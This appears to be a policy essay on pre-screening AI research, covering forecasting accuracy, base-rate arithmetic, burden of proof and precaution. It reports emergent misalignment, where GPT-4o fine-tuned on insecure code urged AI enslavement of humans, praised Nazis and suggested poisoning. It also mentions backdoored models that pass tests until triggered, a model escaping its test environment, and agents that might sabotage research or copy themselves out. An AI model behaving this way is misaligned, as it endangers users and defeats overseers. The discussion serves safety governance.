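Experts in the natural sciences seem able to tell which of their forecasts to trust, which would reduce the harm from poor forecasts. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested human experts and AI models on 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts answered about 20 percent correctly, and the models between 14 and 26 percent. Many questions required a number or an explanation, so guessing would often have scored close to zero. The experts also rated how predictable each result was without doing the experiment. They were right about 5 percent of the time on the results they considered least predictable and about 80 percent of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models' ratings did not indicate how accurate their answers were.

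In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 practitioners who test web pages looked at pairs of page designs and guessed which one had done better with real users. They did no better than chance, guessing right 48.5 percent of the time overall and 49.3 percent when they felt confident. A majority vote didn't help, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

It isn't clear which of these groups AI researchers resemble, because Wen and colleagues asked their experts for a choice and a reason but not how confident they were. If AI researchers are like the natural scientists, a review board would learn more from asking how predictable a result is than from asking what it will be. A project with an unpredictable outcome might then get closer monitoring, even if no one can name a specific danger.

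### The insecure code experiment

The best-known surprise in recent AI safety research came from a project on a different question. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, were studying how well language models understand their own behaviour. They had already trained models on examples of people taking gambles, such as choosing a 50 percent chance of $100 over a certain $50. The models came to favour risky choices and described themselves that way, although the examples never used the word "risk".

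Betley and colleagues then ran the experiment that Starace and colleagues later placed at level 3. They trained several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to answer requests for code with insecure code and no warning. The trained model wrote insecure code, as they expected. When they asked it for ratings out of 100, it gave the security of its code 15 and its own alignment 40.

That low score made the team curious. Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist at the Warsaw University of Technology, suggested asking for a napalm recipe, and the model refused. The team then tried harmless questions. The model's answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazis, and advice to a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze. It gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set.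 The original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley called the discovery "totally accidental", and the team named the effect emergent misalignment.

They then varied the training to find out what caused it. The table combines results from Quanta's article and The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

| Extra training | How the model behaved afterwards |
|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of insecure code without warnings | Often hostile, even on unrelated subjects |
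| 500 such examples | Little misalignment |
| The same requests, answered with secure code | No misalignment |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it for teaching | No misalignment |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the request | Hostile only when the trigger appears |
| Numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 | Hostile |

The teaching version is the most informative. It used the same code, so the flaws alone can't have caused the change. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant quietly harms the person it is helping. OpenAI's researchers later reached a similar explanation, that such training strengthens a "misaligned persona" the model learned earlier from its training text. They also found that further training could reverse the effect.

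Betley and colleagues surveyed AI safety researchers before publication to guard against later claims that the results were predictable. The researchers rated how surprising various possible results would be, and according to The Decoder they found the actual results highly surprising, particularly the admiration for Hitler and the hostility to humans. These ratings are less exact than forecasts because they don't show whether a researcher would have put the chance of a result at 1 percent or 10. But they are good evidence that a panel of specialists would not have listed this outcome as likely.

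No list of restricted topics would have included the danger either. The experiment didn't make models more capable, so neither version of MIRI's Article VIII would have covered it, and no entry on China's list fits it well. Starace and colleagues' scoring system might have flagged the experiment in advance because its training data show an assistant deceiving users, but the flag would have been about insecure code, not about a model saying that AI should enslave people.

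A preliminary trial could also have misled reviewers. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code, and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed less than GPT-4o. A reviewer who insisted on starting with a small model would probably have been reassured. A reviewer who relied on the most obvious safety check would probably have been reassured too, because the model refused to explain how to make napalm.

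Other narrow training data have the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that models trained on flawed data about medicine, finance or sports gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 27 to 35 percent of the time. A developer could produce such a model by accident, from a small batch of bad data that nobody thought worth reviewing. Ordinary training and evaluation at OpenAI also led to serious containment failures in 2026, and the company paused frontier training after a model escaped its test environment, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

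### Predicting misalignment from the training data

Researchers could try to predict emergent misalignment once they knew about it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, trained 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. A forecaster saw the training data and a description of the model, then estimated the probability that a given failure would become noticeably more common.

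When Chen and colleagues directly asked leading AI models whether a training run would produce a particular failure, the models did about as well as chance. On a test with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues got better results by breaking the question up. An AI agent read the training data and rated how strongly it pushed a model towards each failure, and how broadly it pushed towards bad behaviour in general. A simple formula combined these ratings with how common the failure was in other training runs and how prone the model already was to it. This method was right 69.7 percent of the time. Given one case where the failure appeared and one where it didn't, it ranked the case with the failure as riskier about 80 percent of the time.

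GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases almost as well when given the same four numbers, although its probabilities were less accurate. This suggests the main difficulty was knowing what to look for. The formula relied almost entirely on the rating for bad behaviour in general, which nobody would have thought to include before the insecure code experiment.

This study indicates that a reviewer can recognize a dangerous type of project somewhat reliably once someone has discovered it. It doesn't show that a reviewer could recognize a new type, because Chen and colleagues chose all 16 failures in advance. They measured these failures with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to remove risky examples from real training data, the models usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

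### Forecasts of AI progress

A reviewer may also have to predict what future models could do with a project's results, which depends partly on how soon stronger models arrive. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
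| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd | 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |

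Superforecasters, who have the best records on political questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

Some forecasts overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted very fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now. Eighteen months is also a short period, and progress happened to stay on a faster trend that many people had expected to fade. The same forecasters might look too optimistic after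 a slowdown.

Still, if a review board had asked typical experts in 2025 whether a method would soon become dangerous, they would probably have overestimated how much time the board had. The board could correct for this by asking what the method would do in a model a few years ahead of the current one.

Better forecasting tools may help less with review than with other questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear whether they can handle conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the stock market. Reviewers ask conditional questions, because they need to know how much more likely a harm becomes if the project goes ahead. Such forecasts are hard to score, since nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

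### What reviewers notice

*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes a process of the same name that Stanford University has used to review AI proposals before funding them. Researchers can't receive money from participating programmes until they complete it. They describe how their project might harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of faculty from several disciplines then reads their statement and works with them on anything it finds lacking.

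In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, misuse, and unrepresentative data. Of the participating researchers who answered a survey, 58 percent said the review had influenced their project's design. That is a substantial effect for a process that consists mainly of reflection. But the effect is self-reported, and we can't tell from the survey whether the harms the researchers planned for were the ones that would have happened.

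The panel's concerns were nearly all familiar types of harm, so this is evidence that reviewers can recognize known harms in new projects. A panel like Stanford's would probably have noticed that a model trained on insecure code could help hackers, but it's much less likely that anyone on it would have asked whether the model would also praise Hitler.

The NeurIPS conference tried something similar at the end of a project. In 2020 it required authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact, good and bad. The statements named harms such as bias, loss of privacy, lost jobs and damage to the environment. The conference received 9,467 submissions that year. According to its organisers, ethics reviewers examined 13 papers that were otherwise good enough to accept, and their concerns led the conference to reject four and accept seven only conditionally. As with the four projects that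 reached the American pathogen panel, the low number could mean that dangerous work is rare or that reviewers rarely notice it. The following year NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist.

Researchers write impact statements after the work is done, when only its publication can still be controlled. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and universities, recommended in 2021 that research leaders review possible consequences earlier, while a project can still change. It also wanted them to praise researchers who identify harms in their own work, so that reporting those harms would not count against a proposal.

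None of these reviews measured how many dangerous projects it missed. To do that, someone would have to give reviewers old proposals, including some that led to dangerous results, and count how many of those they flagged. Without such a test, estimates of the error rates of a review done before results exist have to rely on assumptions about how good reviewers are.

Early review can be useful even when reviewers can't predict the result, because they can decide in advance what researchers must check. For the insecure code project, they could have required the team to ask the finished model a wide range of ordinary questions before letting anyone else use it. The questions that exposed the problem included "What is your wish?"

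## How many false positives and false negatives should be expected?

Nobody has measured how often a test of AI proposals would flag harmless research or let dangerous research through. Starace and colleagues call it "an empirical question" whether their scoring system puts some projects at too high a level, and there seem to be no error rates for the topic lists or the lines on autonomy either. For now, anyone estimating these rates has to state assumptions and calculate from them.

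The nearest thing to a measurement comes from biology. In *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) searched a biomedical database and found 20,099 papers with the phrase "gain of function" in the title or abstract. After screening them by machine and by hand, they judged that only 145 concerned dangerous research, and 59 of those were reviews or commentary. If a reviewer flagged every paper that used the phrase, more than 99 percent of the flags would be false positives. Godbold and colleagues also had a collection of 62 papers in which scientists gave a microbe some disease-related ability by adding a gene from another species. Only 12 used the phrase, so the same reviewer would have missed the other 50, though not all of those were dangerous. Nobody proposes to regulate research by keyword, but the example shows that a single test can produce many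 false positives and many false negatives.

### When danger is rare

Suppose a board reviews 10,000 AI projects, of which 20 are dangerous. Its test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones and clears 95 percent of the rest. The board flags 16 dangerous projects and misses 4. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,980 harmless projects, which is 499. Only 16 of its 515 flags, about 3 percent, are correct. Because harmless projects far outnumber dangerous ones, even a low error rate produces many more false positives than true positives.

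The table shows what happens if one assumption changes at a time.

| Dangerous projects in 10,000 | Harmless projects cleared | Dangerous projects flagged | Dangerous projects missed | Harmless projects flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 16 | 4 | 499 | 3% |
| 20 | 99.5% | 16 | 4 | 50 | 24% |
| 200 | 95% | 160 | 40 | 490 | 25% |

The share of flags that are correct rises to 24 percent if the test produces a tenth as many false alarms, or if dangerous projects are ten times as common.

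Security agencies have the same problem with lie detectors. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review for the US government, gives an example with almost the same numbers. If 20 of 10,000 employees are serious security violators and the test catches 16 of them, about 1,600 innocent people will also fail. The review found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per hit more than the test's accuracy does. If half of those tested were guilty, as might be true of criminal suspects, at least 83 percent of the people who failed the same test would be guilty.

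If a board demanded stronger evidence before flagging a project, a larger share of its flags would be correct, but it would miss more dangerous projects. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (Fienberg 2002), the statement that launched the review, describes this choice for an agency with 10 spies among 10,000 employees. At a sensitive setting, the polygraph catches eight spies and fails about 1,600 people. At a lenient setting, it fails about 40 people but catches only two spies. Under the simple bell-curve model that the National Research Council uses, an AI board that demanded enough evidence to clear 99.5 percent of harmless projects would catch about 9 of the 20 dangerous ones, and it would need a better test to keep catching 16.

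A second review of the flagged projects can also reduce false positives. If another panel had the original error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would keep about 13 of the 16 dangerous projects and 25 of the 499 harmless ones, so a third of the remaining flags would be right. But the two reviews together would miss 7 dangerous projects instead of 4.

All these figures depend on the base rate of dangerous projects, which nobody knows for AI research. Counting flags won't reveal it, because the board's test would produce about 500 flags if no project was dangerous and 515 if 20 were, and chance alone would typically move the total by about 20 either way. When researchers assess their own work, a low count is even weaker evidence that few projects are dangerous. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* points out that biologists may report few dangerous projects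 because few of them are aware of their work's destructive potential, and because they have a conflict of interest in judging it.

### When is a flag worth its cost?

A flag that is right only 3 percent of the time may still be worthwhile, depending on the loss from each kind of mistake. Let C be the loss from flagging a harmless project and M the loss from missing a dangerous one. Let *p* be the probability that a particular project is dangerous, given everything the board knows about it.

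- If the board flags the project, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*) × C.
- If the board lets it through, the expected cost of a mistake is *p* × M.

The board should flag the project if *p* × M is greater than (1 − *p*) × C, or equivalently, if *p* is greater than C / (C + M).

Doctors can use the same rule to decide whether to treat someone who may not be ill. Because the harms of each error are often hard to quantify, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, suggest starting from the probability and working out how much worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm. For example, a woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has about a 6 percent chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her would be at least about 16 times as bad as treating her unnecessarily.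 Nixon and colleagues judge that it would not be, and recommend waiting. For the board's flags, the corresponding figure is 499/16, or about 31. A board that can't quantify the harm of a catastrophe can still judge whether it would be at least 31 times as bad as a mistaken flag.

If M is 10 times C, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 percent, and the board's flags are not worthwhile. If M is 1,000 times C, the threshold is about 0.1 percent, and the flags are easily worthwhile. Even a board with no test would then have reason to flag every project, since 0.2 percent of them are dangerous. The test helps mainly by identifying projects the board doesn't need to flag. Of the 9,485 projects it clears, only 4 are dangerous, or about 0.04 percent, which is below the threshold.

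Both ratios can apply to the same project, because C depends on whether the flag leads to a review or a ban. Suppose reviewing a harmless project does 1 unit of harm, banning it does 100, and missing a dangerous project does 1,000. A ban then requires a 9 percent probability of danger, but a review requires only 0.1 percent. All 515 flags would justify a review, but banning any of the flagged projects would require further evidence.

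If a review prevents only half the harm, the threshold for a review doubles to 0.2 percent, which is still very low. The option of a review also makes a ban harder to justify. Compared with a review, a ban loses 99 more units if the project is harmless and prevents only the other 500 units of harm if it is dangerous, so the probability of danger has to exceed 99/599, or about 17 percent. Between these two thresholds, a review is the best choice. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a similar range in medicine. A doctor does nothing below a lower threshold, treats the patient without further tests above a higher one, and investigates between the two.

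The rule seems to fail if M is enormous. If a board counts human extinction as the harm from a miss, the threshold falls almost to zero and nearly any project deserves a flag. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster people claim are far from tiny. That reply is reasonable for AI as a whole but weaker for a single project, because the chance that one particular optimiser causes the disaster may be minute even if the total risk is 10 percent.

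*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) has an answer that works better for single projects. It considers whether someone should refuse to drop a pencil in case doing so destroys the world. There is no plausible way for this to happen, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel out. By the same reasoning, a board should include extinction in M only if someone can describe how the project might contribute to it.

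### Very low estimates of risk

The main argument of *Probing the Improbable* concerns experts who calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Their figure is really the probability of disaster if their argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Perhaps one in a thousand arguments for such estimates has a serious flaw, and if this one does, the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

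Physicists made a mistake of this kind before they turned on a particle collider at Brookhaven, near New York. Part of the safety case used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk from a hypothetical form of matter below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the case relied on the Earth's survival so far, which survivors would observe even if such disasters were common. The corrected estimate was even lower, but nobody knew that when the collider started. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to scientific risks that come before a court, and mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

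An AI laboratory might tell the board that its experiment has a one in a million chance of releasing a dangerous model. If one in twenty such arguments is wrong, and the chance of release is 2 percent when the argument is wrong, the overall chance is about 0.1 percent, which is roughly the threshold for a review when M is 1,000 times C. The board would learn more by looking for flaws in the argument than by asking for a more precise number.

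Ord and colleagues recommend having a "red team" try to show the danger and adding safety arguments that don't depend on the first one. For instance, a laboratory could show both that its machines are isolated and that the model is too weak to attack a network. The same caution applies to a reviewer who is almost certain that a project is dangerous, since the reviewer's argument may also be flawed.

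### Errors under the highest-score rule

A board's error rates also depend on how it combines its judgments. Deception Research Levels sets a project's level by the highest of five scores. If each score independently has a 10 percent chance of being too high, the chance that none is too high is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The board could therefore over-rate a project up to 41 percent of the time.

The 41 percent figure is a maximum because an error matters only if it raises the highest score. A project that deserves a 2 on every dimension has the full 41 percent chance of being over-rated. The backdoor study has three scores of 3 and two of 2, so a one-point error raises its level only if it affects one of the 3s, which happens 27 percent of the time. The reward-tampering study is already at the top level, so nobody can over-rate it.

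In return, the rule makes under-rating rare. If each score also has a 10 percent chance of being too low, a project with five equal scores drops a level only if all five are too low, a 1 in 100,000 chance. But the insecure code study is at level 3 because of a single score, so one lenient judgment could lower its level.

Using the median score instead would over-rate the project with five 2s less than 1 percent of the time. However, the median, like an average, could hide a single serious score.

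Errors are probably not independent across dimensions. In Starace and colleagues' results, four of the eight projects received the same score on all five dimensions. If one misunderstanding tends to push every score in the same direction, over-rating falls and under-rating rises, both towards 10 percent.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten laboratories could each carry out the same dangerous project. Each wants to do what is best for the world, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of misjudging the project as safe. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 percent. With N laboratories that each err with probability *q*, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

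When each laboratory can decide alone whether to proceed, the most optimistic one effectively decides for all of them, even if none is selfish or biased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many others could have done the same but had not.

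A shared board could make fewer such mistakes than ten laboratories deciding separately, even if each laboratory were a better judge than the board. If the laboratories obeyed a board that catches 80 percent of dangerous projects, this one would go ahead 20 percent of the time instead of 65 percent. A majority vote among the laboratories would do better, since at least six of the ten would misjudge the project only about once in 7,000 times. This assumes they make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same misleading study, the vote would help much less.

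Laboratories that cannot consult one another can still allow for the unilateralist's curse. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' models, the only possible actor should go ahead if a project's estimated value is above zero. With four possible actors, each should require an estimate about one standard deviation higher. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is not a general flaw of collective action, because it does not affect those who allow for their own fallibility.

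By the same arithmetic, reviewers will block many harmless projects if any one of them has a veto. If ten reviewers must all approve a harmless project, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of thinking it dangerous, they will block it 65 percent of the time. A government that used this rule would miss few dangerous projects, but it would also stop most harmless ones.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is not at all clear their advice would have done more good than harm in the past, since people who defied their contemporaries often started what is now considered progress. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, but *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this history as evidence against their advice. Either way, history is a better guide to projects with recoverable failures than to research that might cause an irreversible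 loss of control.

### Costs the arithmetic leaves out

So far C has included only the loss of one harmless project, but that project might have made AI safer. If one in 500 of the harmless projects that a board stops would have prevented a loss as large as M, each mistaken flag causes an extra loss of M/500 on average. When M is 1,000 times C, this triples the average loss from a mistaken flag and raises the threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. If the proportion is instead one in 20, which is more plausible for a board that mostly sees safety research, the threshold rises to about 5 percent, and the board's flags no longer justify stopping a project.

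Research can also move to a country without a board. If 5 of the 20 dangerous projects do, the test covers only 15 and catches 12, or 60 percent of the original 20. The harmless projects that remain still produce about 499 false alarms.

Some researchers will avoid the subject. Godbold and colleagues think American scientists are probably reluctant to propose important research on how germs spread and cause disease, because they are unsure how officials will apply the gain-of-function policy. The National Research Council similarly warns that the polygraph may discourage good applicants from joining security agencies. Nobody counts these people as false positives, since no test flagged them. Other researchers may keep the project but describe it in blander terms, which would increase false negatives.

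A test may also make people overconfident. The National Research Council worries that agencies will relax their other precautions if they trust the polygraph. It also notes that the prospect of a test may deter violations even if the test detects few of them. The prospect of review by an AI board might likewise lead researchers to drop a dangerous part of a plan before submitting it.

### A small backtest

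Applying these tests to well-known research is one way to compare them. The comparison below is an illustration rather than a measurement, because it covers only a few projects and relies on hindsight. Besides the transformer and the deception studies, it includes two influential papers on language models. In 2020, OpenAI researchers described scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more data, computation and size. In 2022, Google researchers found that models solve harder problems if the prompt includes examples of step-by-step reasoning, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

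| Test | Transformer | Scaling laws | Chain-of-thought prompting | Backdoor and reward-tampering studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty draft | Probably flagged | Probably flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| MIRI's paper | Probably not flagged | Probably flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Limits on computation | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged as a method | Probably not flagged |
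| Deception Research Levels | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope | Flagged |
| Safety gain against capability gain | Flagged, if reviewers foresaw its general use | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Lines on self-improvement and autonomy | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged | Probably not flagged |

The treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It restricts better methods of creating frontier models, which would cover a new architecture and probably a formula for using computation efficiently. The paper's narrower version would probably have allowed the transformer as a translation project.

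Both versions miss chain-of-thought prompting because it changes the prompt, not the model. It was an important step towards today's reasoning models, so anyone who considers those models dangerous should count this as a serious false negative.

The limits on computation in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have missed the transformer and chain-of-thought prompting but flagged the products that developers later built with them. Training the first transformer took far less computation than the limits, and chain-of-thought prompting needed no training, although the largest model in the chain-of-thought study had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. By 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each, starting with GPT-4.

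Deception Research Levels flags both deception studies, but partly with hindsight, since the reward-tampering study reaches level 4 only because of its results.

Whether it would have been correct to flag the transformer as dangerous depends on what one thinks of the AI that followed. Someone who expects that AI to cause human extinction would call the failure to flag the transformer a disastrous false negative, while someone who values the AI's uses in medicine and science would call a ban on the transformer one of the most harmful false positives in history.

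The backtest is even less informative about ordinary research, because it includes only famous projects. A list strict enough to stop the transformer in 2017 would also have stopped many other new architectures that year, most of which had little lasting influence.

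## Who should have to prove what?

In 2017 nobody could have proved that the transformer would be dangerous or that it would be safe, so whether Google's researchers could carry on would have depended only on who had the burden of proof. Reviewers who have only a proposal will often be in this position.

The standard of proof is a separate choice from the burden of proof. Suppose a reviewer has estimated the chance that a project is dangerous. The table shows when the project has to stop under four combinations of burden and standard.

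| Who has the burden | Standard: more likely than not | Standard: 99 percent sure |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers must show that the project is safe | Chance of danger is 50 percent or more | Chance of danger is above 1 percent |
| Reviewer must show that the project is dangerous | Chance of danger is above 50 percent | Chance of danger is 99 percent or more |

Under the looser standard, the burden of proof matters only when danger and safety are equally likely. Under the strict one, a project with a 30 percent chance of danger stops if the researchers must prove it safe and goes ahead if the reviewer must prove it dangerous. Much of the argument about the burden is therefore about the standard. Requiring researchers to be 99 percent sure of safety is arithmetically the same as letting a reviewer stop them over a 1 percent chance of danger. The threshold should be chosen by comparing the harm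 of stopping a safe project with the harm of allowing a dangerous one.

The burden of proof still determines what happens if nobody can estimate the chance of harm, and it gives one side a reason to collect evidence. A developer that has to prove safety hurts its own case by keeping its data private. When METR assessed Anthropic's pace of research, Anthropic did not have to prove safety, and it redacted much of the best evidence.

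### Making developers show that their work is safe

The usual argument for putting the burden on developers is a precautionary principle, which comes in weak and strong forms. Governments adopted a weak form in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference on the environment in 1992. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Anyone who wants a restriction still has to identify a threat and argue that the measure is worth its cost. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners wrote in 1998, takes a strong form and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

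Under the Rio rule, a government could require a company to monitor its self-improving AI without first proving that such AI is dangerous. The Wingspread rule would bar the company from starting until it had shown that the project was safe.

The best-known demand of the stronger kind in AI is a statement that the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

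The signatories disagree about whether the statement they signed calls for a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Both descriptions fit the text, because the prohibition ends when developers meet a condition. Whether it works as a safety requirement or a ban depends on whether they can meet it.

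It is hard to tell which this one is. A company can produce evidence, but a scientific consensus requires other people to accept it, and the statement does not specify whose agreement counts or how broad it must be. Public support isn't a matter of proof, since people could reject even a perfectly safe system. The statement is also about a goal, so it offers little help to a reviewer assessing a proposal for a more efficient optimiser.

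The institute released a poll of Americans at the same time. Hardin reports that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, took the 5 percent figure to mean that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because someone who dislikes unregulated development may accept a regulated race. The 64 percent figure is better evidence of support for putting the burden on developers, although it comes from an organisation that campaigns for this.

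Under proposals for "affirmative safety", a regulator sets a maximum level of risk, and the developer has to argue that its work stays below it. The developer usually makes this argument in a safety case, a type of document that Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts design, training and fine-tuning as development.

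A safety case is a stricter requirement than testing a model and approving it if nothing bad turns up. The backdoored models of Hubinger and colleagues would pass most ordinary tests, because they behave well until the trigger appears. In a safety case, the developer would have to explain why the tests would have found a hidden behaviour if there were one. Anthropic made a commitment of this sort in its 2025 safety policy, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

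METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that such duties should start long before a product exists. An AI agent could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers while staff are still training it, and testing before release would not stop that. Researchers who work with dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology already need strong security long before anyone uses the results. In *Stop!* (2026), Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, applies the same burden to recursive self-improvement. Ralston writes that developers must have clear evidence of safety before taking that step, and that they are nowhere near having it.

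### If governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Those arguments depend on a government being able to step in later if necessary. MIRI's *The Closing Window* questions this. It lists 15 developments that would make AI harder to restrain, and classes five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible. The five that are almost impossible to reverse include continued progress in algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, even if nobody releases it.

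A dangerous AI model is much easier to control before it is trained than after. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips, enough for inspectors to find, but running the finished model takes only a few. The best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. If a government later ordered the developer to delete the model, nobody would know how to prove to a rival country that every copy was gone.

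Research matters because better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a dangerous project needs. In 2025, MIRI was worried that the computation required was falling threefold a year, which is at the low end of the estimates that *The Closing Window* cites. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in about four years. At the high end, 60-fold a year, the same drop would take less than 14 months.

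Nobody can tell in advance when the point of no return will come. It is unclear how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first that can drive dangerous research by itself. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments should act early, because clear evidence may arrive too late to be useful.

This is a good reason not to wait for proof of danger, but it supports a smaller change than it first seems to. The recommended measures are tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor data centres, making companies report what their models can do, and talking to China. They don't amount to a halt, and none requires a researcher to prove that a project is safe. The argument also has no natural stopping point, since people could have made it before every advance of the past decade. It is most convincing for acts that nobody can undo,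 such as releasing a model or publishing a method that makes training far cheaper, and less convincing for an experiment whose results stay on one isolated machine.

### Making critics show that the work is dangerous

The opposite position is a presumption in favour of innovation, under which people may try something new unless someone shows that it will do serious harm. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised the name "permissionless innovation" for it. The research exemption in the EU's AI Act has a similar effect on AI research in Europe.

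The simplest argument against requiring every team to prove its research is safe is that most research is harmless. If 20 projects in 10,000 are dangerous, a rule that lets everything through is right 99.8 percent of the time, while a rule that requires proof of safety burdens 9,980 harmless projects. Proving safety would be harder for small teams than for large companies, which can hire people to write safety cases, yet the large companies are probably doing most of the risky work.

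Benefits are about as hard to foresee as dangers. Nobody writing a proposal in 2017 for better machine translation could have listed everything that people now do with language models. When a project is stopped, the people it would have helped don't know what they lost, so they can't complain. Officials are therefore seldom blamed for preventing a discovery, though they do get blamed for disasters they allowed. A presumption in favour of research may correct for the resulting bias towards caution.

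Supporters can also point out that late regulation has often worked. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that the United States created its aviation regulator after a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, then the deadliest aviation accident. Flying became much safer. But Mark and Scher argue that AI regulation should not wait for a disaster, because society recovers from a plane crash and might not recover from losing control of a system more intelligent than people.

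Lost benefits can be a stronger argument against stopping one project than against delaying all AI research. Suppose, for illustration, that a one-year delay to AI research postpones treatments that would save 100,000 lives a year. About 8 billion people are alive, so counting only them, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of human extinction by more than 100,000 in 8 billion, or 1 in 80,000. Anyone who puts the total risk from AI at several percent could easily believe that a year of safety work would reduce it by that much. But stopping a single medical model could lead to deaths without measurably changing the chance of extinction.

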